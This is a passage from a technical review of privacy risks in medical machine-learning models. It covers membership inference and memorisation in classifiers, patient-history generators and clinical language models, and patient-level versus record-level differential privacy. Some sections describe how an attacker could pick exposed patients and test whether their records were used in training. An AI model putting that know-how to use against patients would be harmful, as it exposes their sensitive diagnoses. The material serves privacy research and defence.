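The rates in the worked example, 1% and 0.1%, are averages over many people. Jälkö and colleagues prove that when auditors pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold, the true-positive and false-positive rates equal the averages of the individual records' rates. With an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, most people may have almost no false alarms while a few have frequent ones. Applying the formula to one targeted patient requires that patient's own rates.

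The table gives these values for patients with different AUCs, assuming two bell curves of equal width and an attacker who can set the false-positive rate at exactly 0.1% for each patient.

| AUC for this patient | True-positive rate | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.35% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.878 (0.95 after the simple correction) | 7.4% | 89% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 96% | 69% |
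| 0.99 | 58% | 98% | 85% |

For a patient with a true AUC of 0.95, the attack meets the reliability condition of Jebreel and colleagues at the 10% prior they use. It narrowly fails after the correction for overlapping training data. The AUC of 0.61 against the public CheXpert model falls far short of the condition, but that figure is pooled across patients, some of whom may have much higher values.

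In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr measured how often an attack could tell that each CIFAR-10 image had been used in training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each image, the attack detected the most exposed images 99.9% of the time, compared with an average of about 4% across all images.

The base-rate argument is sound for an attacker who screens thousands of people to find members, but it doesn't show that a particular patient is safe. The table favors the attacker in one respect, however, because in practice the threshold would drift, as it did in Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments. A false-positive rate ten times higher than intended would weaken many of the table's stronger results.

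### Finding the exposed patients from outside

Knolle and colleagues could identify the exposed patients because they had all the training data and 200 models. An attacker interested in one named person doesn't need a list of exposed patients. The attacker can train reference models with and without that person's record to learn how far apart the two bell curves are, and so whether the target model's output can reveal if the record was used in training. A blackmailer willing to target anyone would first need to find the exposed patients.

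Records far from their nearest neighbours are more vulnerable, and an attacker with a similar dataset can measure this distance with little compute before attacking. *Achilles' Heels* (2023) uses this distance to choose targets among records used to produce synthetic data. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) finds that the most exposed records both strongly influence the model and fit it poorly. A radiologist could probably guess some of them, such as the occasional mammogram with a suspicious mass.

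A guess of this kind only narrows down which records to test. One attack reviewed by Jebreel and colleagues selected the 10% of records farthest from their neighbours, then trained 50 reference models to test them. On handwritten digits, it produced no false positives but identified only one member.

The best method that needs little computation is available only to the developer, because it uses training losses that outsiders never see. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, save each record's loss throughout training and measure its spread as the range containing the middle half of the values. Of the 1% of records whose losses varied most, 92% were among those most vulnerable to leading attacks. The method requires no additional models, so a hospital could check its patients' risk before releasing a model with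 almost no extra computation.

Training 200 models is also easier than the cost condition suggests. That condition counts models regardless of size, so it treats 200 small networks as far more demanding than one enormous one. Those 900 hours on one processor cover Knolle and colleagues' whole study, with more than 1,400 models. A criminal group could manage that. Large networks and full-size images would take far more computing time, and the attacker would still need records similar to the hospital's.

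Even a well-funded outsider may end up with the wrong list of exposed patients. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated LiRA with different random starting points and found that the records it flagged at a very low false-positive rate changed greatly from run to run. The ranking of records by risk was steadier, but the very top of it was still unstable when it came from a single run. The hospital's own model also comes from a single run, so the records it exposes may differ from those an outsider flags. For now, outsiders can probably narrow the search to unusual patients but cannot reliably name the ones a given model exposes. That lowers the risk of mass attacks more than the risk to a person someone has already targeted.

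### Training the same models with noise

Jebreel and colleagues recommend first checking whether the data allow disclosure. If they do, developers should prevent overfitting and alter the risky data, for instance by training on a sample of the patients or replacing outlying values with artificial ones. They consider the performance loss from differential privacy too large, since in health care even a 1% drop can have serious consequences. Knolle and colleagues instead recommend differential privacy, strict limits on who can use the model, or both.

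Their audit gives some reason to doubt that the milder measures are enough, because they had already taken steps against overfitting and still found exposed patients. Replacing outliers could also put other patients at risk. *Achilles' Heels* cites earlier work in which removing the most vulnerable records made the remaining ones more vulnerable. The filter that Modi and colleagues tested did not have this effect, so it may depend on the method. Either way, the developer must first identify the patients at risk, whereas differential privacy protects them without this step.

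Knolle and colleagues retrained their electrocardiogram and mammogram models with DP-Adam, a close relative of DP-SGD, at several privacy budgets, each covering a single record. Stricter budgets lowered the patients' scores, and in most settings no patient exceeded the highest AUC that the guarantee allows for one record. The researchers tuned the private models only at the very loose budget of ε = 100, so their diagnostic results at stricter budgets probably look worse than they need to. The later section on chest X-rays examines the diagnostic performance lost to private training.

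At ε = 1, some patients exceeded the limit. Knolle and colleagues explain that a guarantee for one record does not cover a patient who contributed several, and they conclude that complete protection requires a guarantee for each patient. Measurement error could also account for some of these cases. With Gaussian noise, ε = 1 limits the AUC to roughly 0.58. With 100 models of each kind, a record that leaks nothing would exceed that limit by chance about one time in 40. A patient's score is the highest among their records, which raises that chance for patients with more than one. An audit with several thousand models could tell the two causes apart, but whatever it found, a guarantee for one record would still not cover a patient with several.

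Knolle told Physics World that few hospitals or clinics have adopted differential privacy so far. Limiting access to models is a more common protection, but it only stops outsiders from querying them, not a malicious employee with a login.

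## Models that generate patient histories and clinical text

Knolle and colleagues attacked classifiers that output a few probabilities about a record the attacker already holds. A generative model produces new material, such as the next entries in a patient's history or the rest of a doctor's note, so an attacker may be able to extract a training record's contents as well as detect that the record was used. A correct prediction about a patient does not prove a leak, because a model that follows a series of insulin prescriptions with a diagnosis of diabetes may have learned only that the two go together.

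### How a model continues a patient's timeline

Developers first convert each patient's record into a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed list. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, 2026) did this for MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston. They put each patient's events in chronological order. Diagnoses and drugs become standard medical codes, a laboratory value becomes the tenth of the range it falls in, and special tokens mark the time between events. The list has about 4,500 tokens, and the median patient's history is 337 tokens long.

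During training, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token at each point in a history. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next, so the model becomes more confident in that history, just as a classifier becomes more confident on its training records. To continue a timeline, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Repeating this process from the same starting point gives many possible futures. If 31 out of 100 contain a diagnosis of alcohol abuse, the model's probability for that diagnosis is in effect 31%. Foresight, a model of English patient records that a later section covers, also forecasts this way.

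An attacker can do the same by giving the model the start of someone's history as a prompt and reading the continuations.

### How much the attacker has to know

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model that generates patient histories and was trained on MIMIC-IV. They assumed an attacker who can only send prompts, and tried empty prompts, prompts with only demographics (in practice the patient's age), and prompts with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record.

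They first measured how close the model's next 100 codes came to the true ones for 3,000 patients in the training data. Their distance measure is the smallest total change needed to turn one sequence into the other, where swapping one code for another counts as a larger change if their meanings differ or they occur at different times. Longer prompts produced closer continuations. But the closest ones came from short histories full of routine blood tests with normal results, which contain little sensitive information.

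The second test therefore covered only sensitive diagnoses: infections such as HIV and hepatitis, substance abuse, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed codes directly related to the condition from each prompt and counted how many continuations contained the condition. They treated a prediction as confident if more than 30% of continuations did. The AUC in the table compares patients with and without the condition.

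| Condition | Patients who have it | AUC, demographics only | AUC, 10 codes | AUC, 20 codes | AUC, 50 codes | Confident predictions that were right, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 23 of 56 |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 162 of 281 |
| Mental illness | 6.0% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 202 of 280 |

The paper labels 23, 162 and 202 as the numbers of positive predictions, but its precision figures make sense only if these are the numbers of correct positive predictions. The totals in the last column are calculated from those precision figures.

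Demographics alone never led to a confident prediction. Their AUC is slightly above 0.5 because some conditions are more common at certain ages. With 50 codes, 72% of the model's confident predictions of mental illness were correct, although only 6% of the patients had a mental illness. Those predictions identified only 11% of the patients with mental illness, compared with 2% for infectious disease.

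An attacker who already has 50 codes from someone's hospital record may not need the model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's researchers, says in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is "very little risk of harm" if an attack requires the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. This argument is less convincing when the attacker has only part of the record. A breach at a testing laboratory, for example, could expose years of blood results but no psychiatric diagnoses, which the attacker might then try to extract from the model. The same article reports 747 breaches of US health data, each affecting more than 500 people, in the previous 24 months.

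### Telling memorisation from medical inference

A doctor who read the same 50 codes could also guess some of these diagnoses, for instance from the patient's medicines. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore looked at individual cases to tell whether the model had inferred a diagnosis or memorised it.

One prompt included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, and more than 30% of its continuations contained an HIV diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues call this meaningful reasoning because they consider low CD8 counts common in people with HIV. That explanation is questionable, since HIV mainly depletes a related cell type, CD4, and often raises the CD8 count. Their conclusion still holds because doctors commonly measure the two counts together to monitor HIV, so the test itself is a clue whatever its result.

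Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and soon discharged. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure because they see nothing in the prompt that points to alcohol. That is debatable too, since heavy drinking is a common cause of falls and 31% is barely above the threshold.

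They then changed only the identifying details in such prompts. If the model had memorised one particular 48-year-old, the diagnosis should disappear when the prompt gives the age as 47. If it had learned a general pattern, its predictions should change gradually with age. For two patients, one with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, and predictions of alcohol abuse fell for much older people. Both results suggest that the model had learned general patterns.

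This test catches memorisation only if the memorised output depends on the detail that the auditor changes. If a model recognised a patient by an unusual run of blood results, changing the patient's age would not change the predicted diagnosis, and the model would pass. Tonekaboni and colleagues checked the method on a toy model built to produce a rare digit whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. Changing the 0 reduced how often the model produced that digit from 100% to about 2.5%. The result shows that the test works when the auditor changes the trigger, but with a real patient's record the auditor may well not do so.

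### Patients the model never trained on

A more direct way to detect memorisation is to run the same attack on patients outside the training data. The model can only infer their diagnoses, so if the attack succeeds more often on training patients, the difference comes from training on their data. The table above does not include this comparison.

Tonekaboni and colleagues compared training and test patients in a membership attack, using 10,000 histories from the two datasets. They gave the model up to 1,024 tokens of each history and scored it by the probabilities of its least likely tokens. Training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another test, they trained a separate classifier to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt. The AUC never exceeded 0.57. This is weak evidence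 of safety, because many of the results are exactly 0.500, the value for a classifier that gives every patient the same answer. The model's own continuations of equally long prompts had reached 0.75, so its internal representations must contain information that the classifier missed.

Stibbe and colleagues made the missing comparison using a different model, which they trained on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They prompted it with the shortest opening of a patient's history that distinguished it from all others in the training data, and measured how often the model's continuations contained a diagnosis of depression.

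| Patients | In the training data | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| With depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model predicted depression about five percentage points more often for patients who had it than for those who did not. It did about equally well for people it had never trained on, so the predictions came from inference rather than memorisation. The test could still have missed some memorisation, because the prompts were short and the continuations sometimes ended long before the point in the history where the diagnosis appears. With much longer prompts, the model reproduced the next 100 tokens 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for others.

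Stibbe and colleagues also trained a second model on histories that each ended with a random label, A or B. Medical knowledge cannot help predict a random label, so any success above chance comes from memorisation. Given the rest of the history, the model predicted the label with an AUC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for other patients. When they deliberately overfitted a model to only 1,000 patients, the AUC for training patients was 1.000.

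The full model therefore memorised a little about its patients, and the amount depends heavily on the number of patients. An AUC of 0.549 is possible even if the model memorised a few patients' data well, but Stibbe and colleagues found that it recovered few labels with high confidence. Still, each label appeared only once, whereas a real diagnosis often recurs throughout a patient's record and may be easier to memorise.

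### Rare diagnoses and unusual images

The last of the six tests on EHRMamba2 covered patients who are easy to single out. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once in the training data. Two prompts raised concern, one with a code for sedative dependence and one with a code for a mild manic episode. An attacker who could write either prompt would already know the sensitive condition and would learn little from the answer. For patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the data, the model made no confident predictions at any prompt length.

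Rarity is also a poor guide to memorisation in medical images. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, an audit presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues took models already trained on large image collections and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a smaller medical dataset. They compared each model's loss on an image with the loss of an otherwise identical model trained without that image. Every combination of model and dataset showed some memorisation, but the rarest class of image was not the most memorised.

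An image's appearance also affected memorisation. Parampottupadam and colleagues made the same greyscale change to two classes that were about equally rare, and memorisation rose in one and fell in the other. In a dataset where all classes were equally common, the change raised the memorisation score from 0.004 to 0.480. This fits the first section's account of training, in which a record stands out because the others do not resemble it. Rare diseases often produce such images, but a common disease photographed with unusual equipment could too. A hospital that gives extra protection only to its rarest diagnoses would miss patients with common diseases whose images are unusual. Private fine-tuning at ε = 1 does not require identifying unusual images, and it reduced leakage from the most memorised class by 90%.

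### Language models trained on clinical text

Attacks on medical language models have given very different results. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, which answers questions about a patient's hospital record. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 others and flagged the pairs with the lowest loss as likely training data. The AUC was 0.54. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 1.46% of the training pairs. At that rate, a flag would raise the estimated probability that a pair was in the training data from 10% to only 14%.

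Rewording the questions and answers made no real difference. The attack identified 1.59% of the training examples at the same false-positive rate, so an attacker would not need the exact training text. The study is a work in progress and did not train reference models, which would have allowed a stronger attack.

Other fine-tuned models leak much more. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports strong membership signals from small language models fine-tuned on clinical notes. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), the same loss attack on the same model identified 4.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate after fine-tuning on one medical dataset, and 26.6% after fine-tuning on another. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, review attacks that reach an AUC near 0.9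 on small fine-tuned models and about 0.5 on large models trained on varied text. They attribute the gap to the size and variety of the training data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes is closer to the vulnerable case.

Some models also reproduce text from their training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system to suggest diagnoses. They then prompted the models with the start of each record. A fine-tuned Llama model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original 2.3% of the time with 50-token prompts and 28% of the time with 500-token prompts. Without fine-tuning, the figures were 0% and 7%, so some of the overlap comes from standard phrases or text repeated from the prompt.

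The fine-tuned model's outputs contained 3,192 correct identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues had deliberately left in the records the identifiers that a hospital would normally remove. But when they checked 200 outputs by hand, they found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details that de-identification does not usually cover, including histories of substance abuse and family trauma.

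Stopping training early limits this kind of copying but does not prevent it. In a second model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

### Private training on radiology reports

In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) also saw copying in radiology reports. When they asked a fine-tuned GPT-2 model to complete a report, it reproduced one patient's measurement, 24 × 17 mm. They then used DP-SGD to train small language models to identify which of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, a chest X-ray report mentions.

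To limit the noise, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to each model. LoRA leaves an existing table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 weights, while a 768-by-8 B and an 8-by-768 A contain only 12,288 between them. The total noise in DP-SGD grows with the square root of the number of weights trained, so training 1/48 as many weights reduces the noise to about one-seventh, relative to the clipped gradients.

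Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured performance with a weighted F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. The private model scored up to 0.89 at ε = 10, LoRA without noise scored 0.90, and ordinary training of all the weights scored 0.96. Most of the loss therefore came from LoRA rather than the noise, but a hospital able to train every weight would still lose the full difference by choosing the private model. The scores measure agreement with labels from another language model, not with radiologists.

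The evidence for privacy is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe ε = 10 as strong protection, but their own scale ranks it as weak. They also give the noise level as σ = 1.25/ε, which omits δ and the number of training updates. A valid privacy budget depends on both, so a hospital should recalculate ε from the actual training settings before relying on it. The researchers did not run a membership attack. Completions resembled the original reports less at stricter budgets, but that would also happen if the model wrote worse reports.

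### Private training and invented facts

Models that write text can state things that are false, whereas a classifier that loses some accuracy makes more mistakes on a fixed list of findings. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training makes the problem of false statements worse. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were new to it, then had it write articles from their titles. A program split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the original.

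| Model | Correct claims, articles on AI | Correct claims, articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of what the model would otherwise have learned, and all of it on the AI articles at ε = 8. The differences were small, and on the AI articles at ε = 16 the gap between private and non-private training was not significant. Human reviewers who checked a sample found fewer claims supported by the source in the private model's output. VaultGemma, which Google trained privately from the start, also did worse than its non-private counterparts.

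Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors partly to noise, which spreads the model's probability over more candidate words, so the model picks a wrong one more often. A hospital could easily overlook these errors because private models often had better perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, while getting more facts wrong.

In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts that each appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, over 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, not of 60 that agree, so it does not require this failure. The failure comes from how DP-SGD trains, and a better method might avoid it.

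None of these experiments used medical text. A private model is supposed not to learn an individual patient's details, and the danger is that it will invent plausible but false ones, for example in a discharge summary. Private fine-tuning left the facts GPT-J had already learned almost unchanged. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model with differential privacy can therefore probably keep the model's general medical knowledge, but should not expect the model to learn how to treat a rare disease from a few dozen of the hospital's records.

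## Patients who contribute more than one record

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one unit of data can influence a model. Developers of private medical models usually choose one record as the unit, so the guarantee is the same whether a few dozen records of a rare disease come from a few dozen patients or from one. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private artificial data, distinguishes example-level privacy, where the unit is one item such as an image, from user-level privacy, where the unit is everything one person contributed. Guarantees for different units are generally not comparable. An ε of 2 for each image may protect a patient less than an ε of 8 for each patient.

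Researchers who train medical imaging models privately usually choose the image, not the patient, as the unit of privacy. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) first describe differential privacy as a limit on the influence of any single patient. They later acknowledge that their guarantee covers one chest X-ray, and cite earlier medical studies alongside that choice. The difference matters because few large datasets come close to having one image per patient.

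| Dataset | Images | Patients | Images per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED (mammograms) | 360,159 | 19,429 | 18.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR, all chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 5.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR, frontal views only | 215,186 | 62,094 | 3.5 |
| CheXpert Plus, frontal views only | 157,745 | 57,848 | 2.7 |
| PadChest, frontal views only | 110,525 | 67,205 | 1.6 |
| ReXGradient-160K, frontal views only | 128,553 | 87,965 | 1.5 |

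The people who contribute the most records get the weakest protection, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out for text. In a hospital, these people tend to be patients with long or serious illnesses, who may have the most information they want to keep private.

### Adding up one patient's images

A guarantee for one image implies a weaker one for several. Suppose a patient has k images in the training data. Let P₀ be the probability of some set of results when all k are present, P₁ the probability after removing one, and so on down to P_k, when none remain. Each pair of neighbouring datasets differs by one image, so P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε P₂ + δ. Putting the second inequality into the first gives

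P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

After k steps, the factor in front of P_k is e^(kε), and δ has a multiplier of 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). That sum has k terms, none larger than the last, so the patient as a whole has a guarantee of

(kε, k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ).

Under the group-privacy formula, ε grows in proportion to the number of images a patient contributes, but δ grows exponentially. Once δ reaches 1, any procedure satisfies the differential privacy inequality, including one that publishes the patient's X-rays.

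### A patient with 124 X-rays

In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a model they had trained privately. They started from BioViL-T, a public model that turns X-rays and radiology reports into lists of numbers so that software can compare an image with a text. They fine-tuned its last layers on 154,611 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR for a study on matching X-rays to reports, which a later section describes. The guarantee was ε = 1.99 and δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶ for each image. These figures account for all 150 passes through the data, as they strictly should, although the team kept the version from the 18th pass.

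One patient in the MIMIC-CXR collection had 124 frontal images. For this patient, the formula gives ε ≈ 247 and a δ of around 10¹⁰³, a bound that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues call vacuous. The table shows that the formula stops giving a useful bound at far fewer images. The last column gives a separate estimate, explained below, of how often the best possible attacker, starting from even odds, could correctly tell whether the patient's images were in the data.

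| Images from one patient | ε by the formula | δ by the formula | Attacker's highest accuracy, bell-curve estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.000006 | 60% |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.00009 | 69% |
| 5 | 9.96 | 0.09 | 89% |
| 6 | 11.9 | 0.76 | 93% |
| 7 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 96% |
| 124 | 247 | about 10¹⁰³ | 100% |

A little of this comes from rounding every term of the sum up to the largest. Adding the exact terms lowers δ for five images from 0.09 to 0.02, but δ for seven images is still 1.07.

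The general formula is not specific to DP-SGD, so an empty bound does not show that anything leaked. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024), Arun Ganesh of Google worked out the guarantee for DP-SGD directly, starting from the number of a patient's images that land in each random batch. When batches are small, that number is usually zero or one. The patient can shift the sum of gradients by at most that number times the clipping length C, and a privacy accountant can add up these random shifts over the whole run. For 2,000 updates with 1% batches and σ = 1, a tool in the TensorFlow Privacy library gave ε = ∞ for groups of nine or more, because the general formula needs a δ too small for the software to handle. Ganesh found that the true ε stayed close to the group size times the ε for one record.

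The last column of the table gives a rougher estimate based on the same idea. It models the whole run as a comparison between two bell curves, as in the earlier account of DP-SGD. A guarantee of ε = 1.99 at this δ corresponds to a distance of about 0.49 between the curves, and k images multiply that distance by about k. By this estimate, a patient with two images still has meaningful protection, because the best attacker is right 69% of the time, compared with the 98% the formula would allow. Little protection remains with seven images, and none with 124.

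This estimate describes the worst case, in which the attacker sees every update and all the patient's images push the weights in the same direction as far as clipping allows. Real images won't do that throughout training. But Ganesh showed that some dataset reaches the limit, so better accounting alone cannot give the patient with 124 images a stronger guarantee. Knolle and colleagues' audit, in which some patients exceeded the limit for one record at ε = 1, suggests that the problem can also arise in practice.

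The X-ray model's guarantee is also limited to the 263,424 weights in the layers that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained. BioViL-T's developers list MIMIC-CXR among the sources for the rest of the model, so patients in the private stage may have contributed to an earlier stage that had no privacy protection.

The usual way of training such models also invalidates the privacy proof. The model learns to match each X-ray to its own report rather than to the other reports in the batch. Removing one patient's image therefore changes the gradients of all the others, and clipping each gradient no longer limits the total change. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues instead compared each X-ray with a fixed set of 4,096 cases from other patients. This makes the proof valid for the training images but leaves those 4,096 cases unprotected. They also trained a version in the usual way, and the privacy accountant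 calculated the same ε even though the proof did not apply.

### Training on patients instead of images

Developers can make the patient the unit from the start. The method changes three steps of DP-SGD:

1. The program draws a random batch of patients, not images.
2. It averages the gradients of all the images from each patient in the batch, up to some maximum number of images.
3. It clips each patient's average to length C, then adds up the results and adds noise as before.

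Removing a patient now changes the sum by at most C, whether the patient has one image or 124, so the ordinary accounting gives a patient-level ε. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that this would have required a new training run.

Protecting whole patients instead of single images makes the average gradient noisier, because there are fewer patients than images. The noise in the average gradient is σC divided by the number of units (patients or images) in the batch. The frontal images in MIMIC-CXR outnumber the patients they come from by 3.5 to 1, so with full batches and the same σ, the noise is 3.5 times larger relative to the clipping length C. For the mammograms in EMBED, it is 18.5 times larger. Averaging a patient's images gives a steadier gradient than a single image does, which partly offsets the added noise.

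A developer could instead keep one image per patient, and the usual per-image guarantee would then cover the patient without any change to the software. That would discard 71% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR and 39% of those in PadChest, including follow-up scans that show how a disease progresses.

Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, looked for the best compromise between adding noise and discarding data. They capped the number of examples from each person, because a few people with a lot of data would otherwise require far more noise for everyone. They then compared two ways of protecting each person. One samples examples individually, as ordinary DP-SGD does, and adds enough noise to protect all of a person's examples as a group. The other samples people and uses all the examples each has left after the cap.

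The first method had looked impractical because earlier analyses relied on the general group formula. Accounting designed for DP-SGD reduced the noise it needed by orders of magnitude, and the median number of examples per person worked well as the cap. Ganesh and Charles compared the two methods by fine-tuning a language model with 350 million weights on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and on news articles. Sampling people was better in most of the tests. The exceptions were on the news articles, when they required more privacy or used little computing power. Both methods beat the model without fine-tuning.

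This is good evidence that developers who start from a public model can feasibly protect all of a person's records together. It is weaker evidence about how much performance a hospital's model would lose, because programmers' questions are easier to replace than scans of a rare disease, and the unimproved model is easy to beat.

Some federated projects use a still larger unit. The guarantee in *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) limits the influence of a participant's entire dataset. If each participant is a hospital, this protects every patient who attended only one of them, however many scans they had. But hiding a whole hospital among a few others requires much more relative noise than hiding one patient among thousands.

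The study's software also added unnecessary noise. The participants had frozen the part of the model that reads text, so their updates to it were exactly zero, but the software still added noise to those weights in every round and saved the result in the shared model. This did nothing for privacy, since the frozen weights carried no information about the participants' data, and it altered a component that was meant to stay fixed.

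### VaultGemma and a patient's notes

For language models, the unit that differential privacy protects is usually a stretch of text. Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 English words.

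To train efficiently, the developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence can hold part of a document or several documents. Their mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and they counted each copy as a separate unit. For a short document that appears seven times, the group formula gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0001.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the Google blog post *VaultGemma* that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model essentially lacks it, because its answers are statistically similar to those of a model never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. They add that protecting each user would be better wherever developers can tell which data belongs to which user.

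Hospitals can tell which notes belong to the same patient, since every note is in a patient's file. Suppose a hospital trained a language model on its notes with VaultGemma's settings. A patient's HIV status might appear in the admission note, daily progress notes, pharmacy entries and the discharge letter. The guarantee would cover each sequence separately, and by the group formula it would be meaningless for anyone whose notes fill twelve sequences, or about 9,000 words. The bound stays meaningful for more records than in the X-ray model only because VaultGemma's δ is about 50,000 times smaller.

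The model might not learn the diagnosis. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues described earlier, a small model trained at ε = 13 or below did not learn any of the invented facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass over the training data. The hospital would therefore have some reason to expect that the model would not learn the diagnosis from a few dozen mentions, but it would not have proof.

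The memorisation test in the technical report does not rule out leakage about patients with several records either. The developers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, while every non-private Gemma model had reproduced some text. This kind of test detects copying of a single passage, so it would not detect whether a model had learned a patient's diagnosis from many differently worded notes.

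Even this level of protection hurt performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and 6.0 for GPT-2, a much older model. A hospital that wanted the same ε for each patient would need to add even more noise or train on data from more patients.

### Records about several people

Grouping records by patient assumes that each record concerns one person. A genetic counsellor's note, however, may describe a mother, her daughter and an aunt, and a child's file may record that the mother has Huntington's disease. If the hospital assigns that file to the child alone, removing all the mother's own records leaves her diagnosis in the training data.

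In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) give the example of an email that wishes its recipient a good recovery from surgery. The usual approach would assign the email to its sender, although the sensitive information is about the recipient. They instead attach each record to everyone it involves. Two datasets are then neighbours if they differ only in the contents of the records attached to one person, by any amount. For a patient, the guarantee would mean that the model would be nearly the same if the hospital had replaced the text of every note involving her.

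Averaging each person's gradients no longer works, because a shared note would enter several people's averages. Ganesh and colleagues instead train on a subset of records in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times, with enough noise to hide up to that many records from any one person. Suppose a clinic has five notes on four relatives, and the mother appears in four of the notes. If the cap is two, the clinic can use at most two of her notes plus the one without her, so it loses at least two.

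Finding the largest possible subset of records is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A simple procedure that adds records greedily compared well with more elaborate ones in most of the tests. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a method that spreads the selection over many computers and allows a different cap for each person. But a hospital could not safely use that option to give patients with HIV a lower cap, because the proof requires that the selection not depend on what the records contain.

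The greedy procedure favours records that involve fewer people. In medicine, it would tend to drop notes about families first, and a model would need those notes to learn about inherited disease.

The definition also does not formally hide that someone is in the data, because it protects the contents of a person's records but treats the list of who appears in which record as fixed. Ganesh and colleagues chose it because methods that also hide a person's presence would not scale to even modest models. They know of only very fragile examples where this gap causes a leak, and they consider a practical attack unlikely. If a clinic's patients all have one disease, being in the data reveals the diagnosis. The clinic would be relying on the judgment that an attack is unlikely, rather than on a proof, to keep that hidden.

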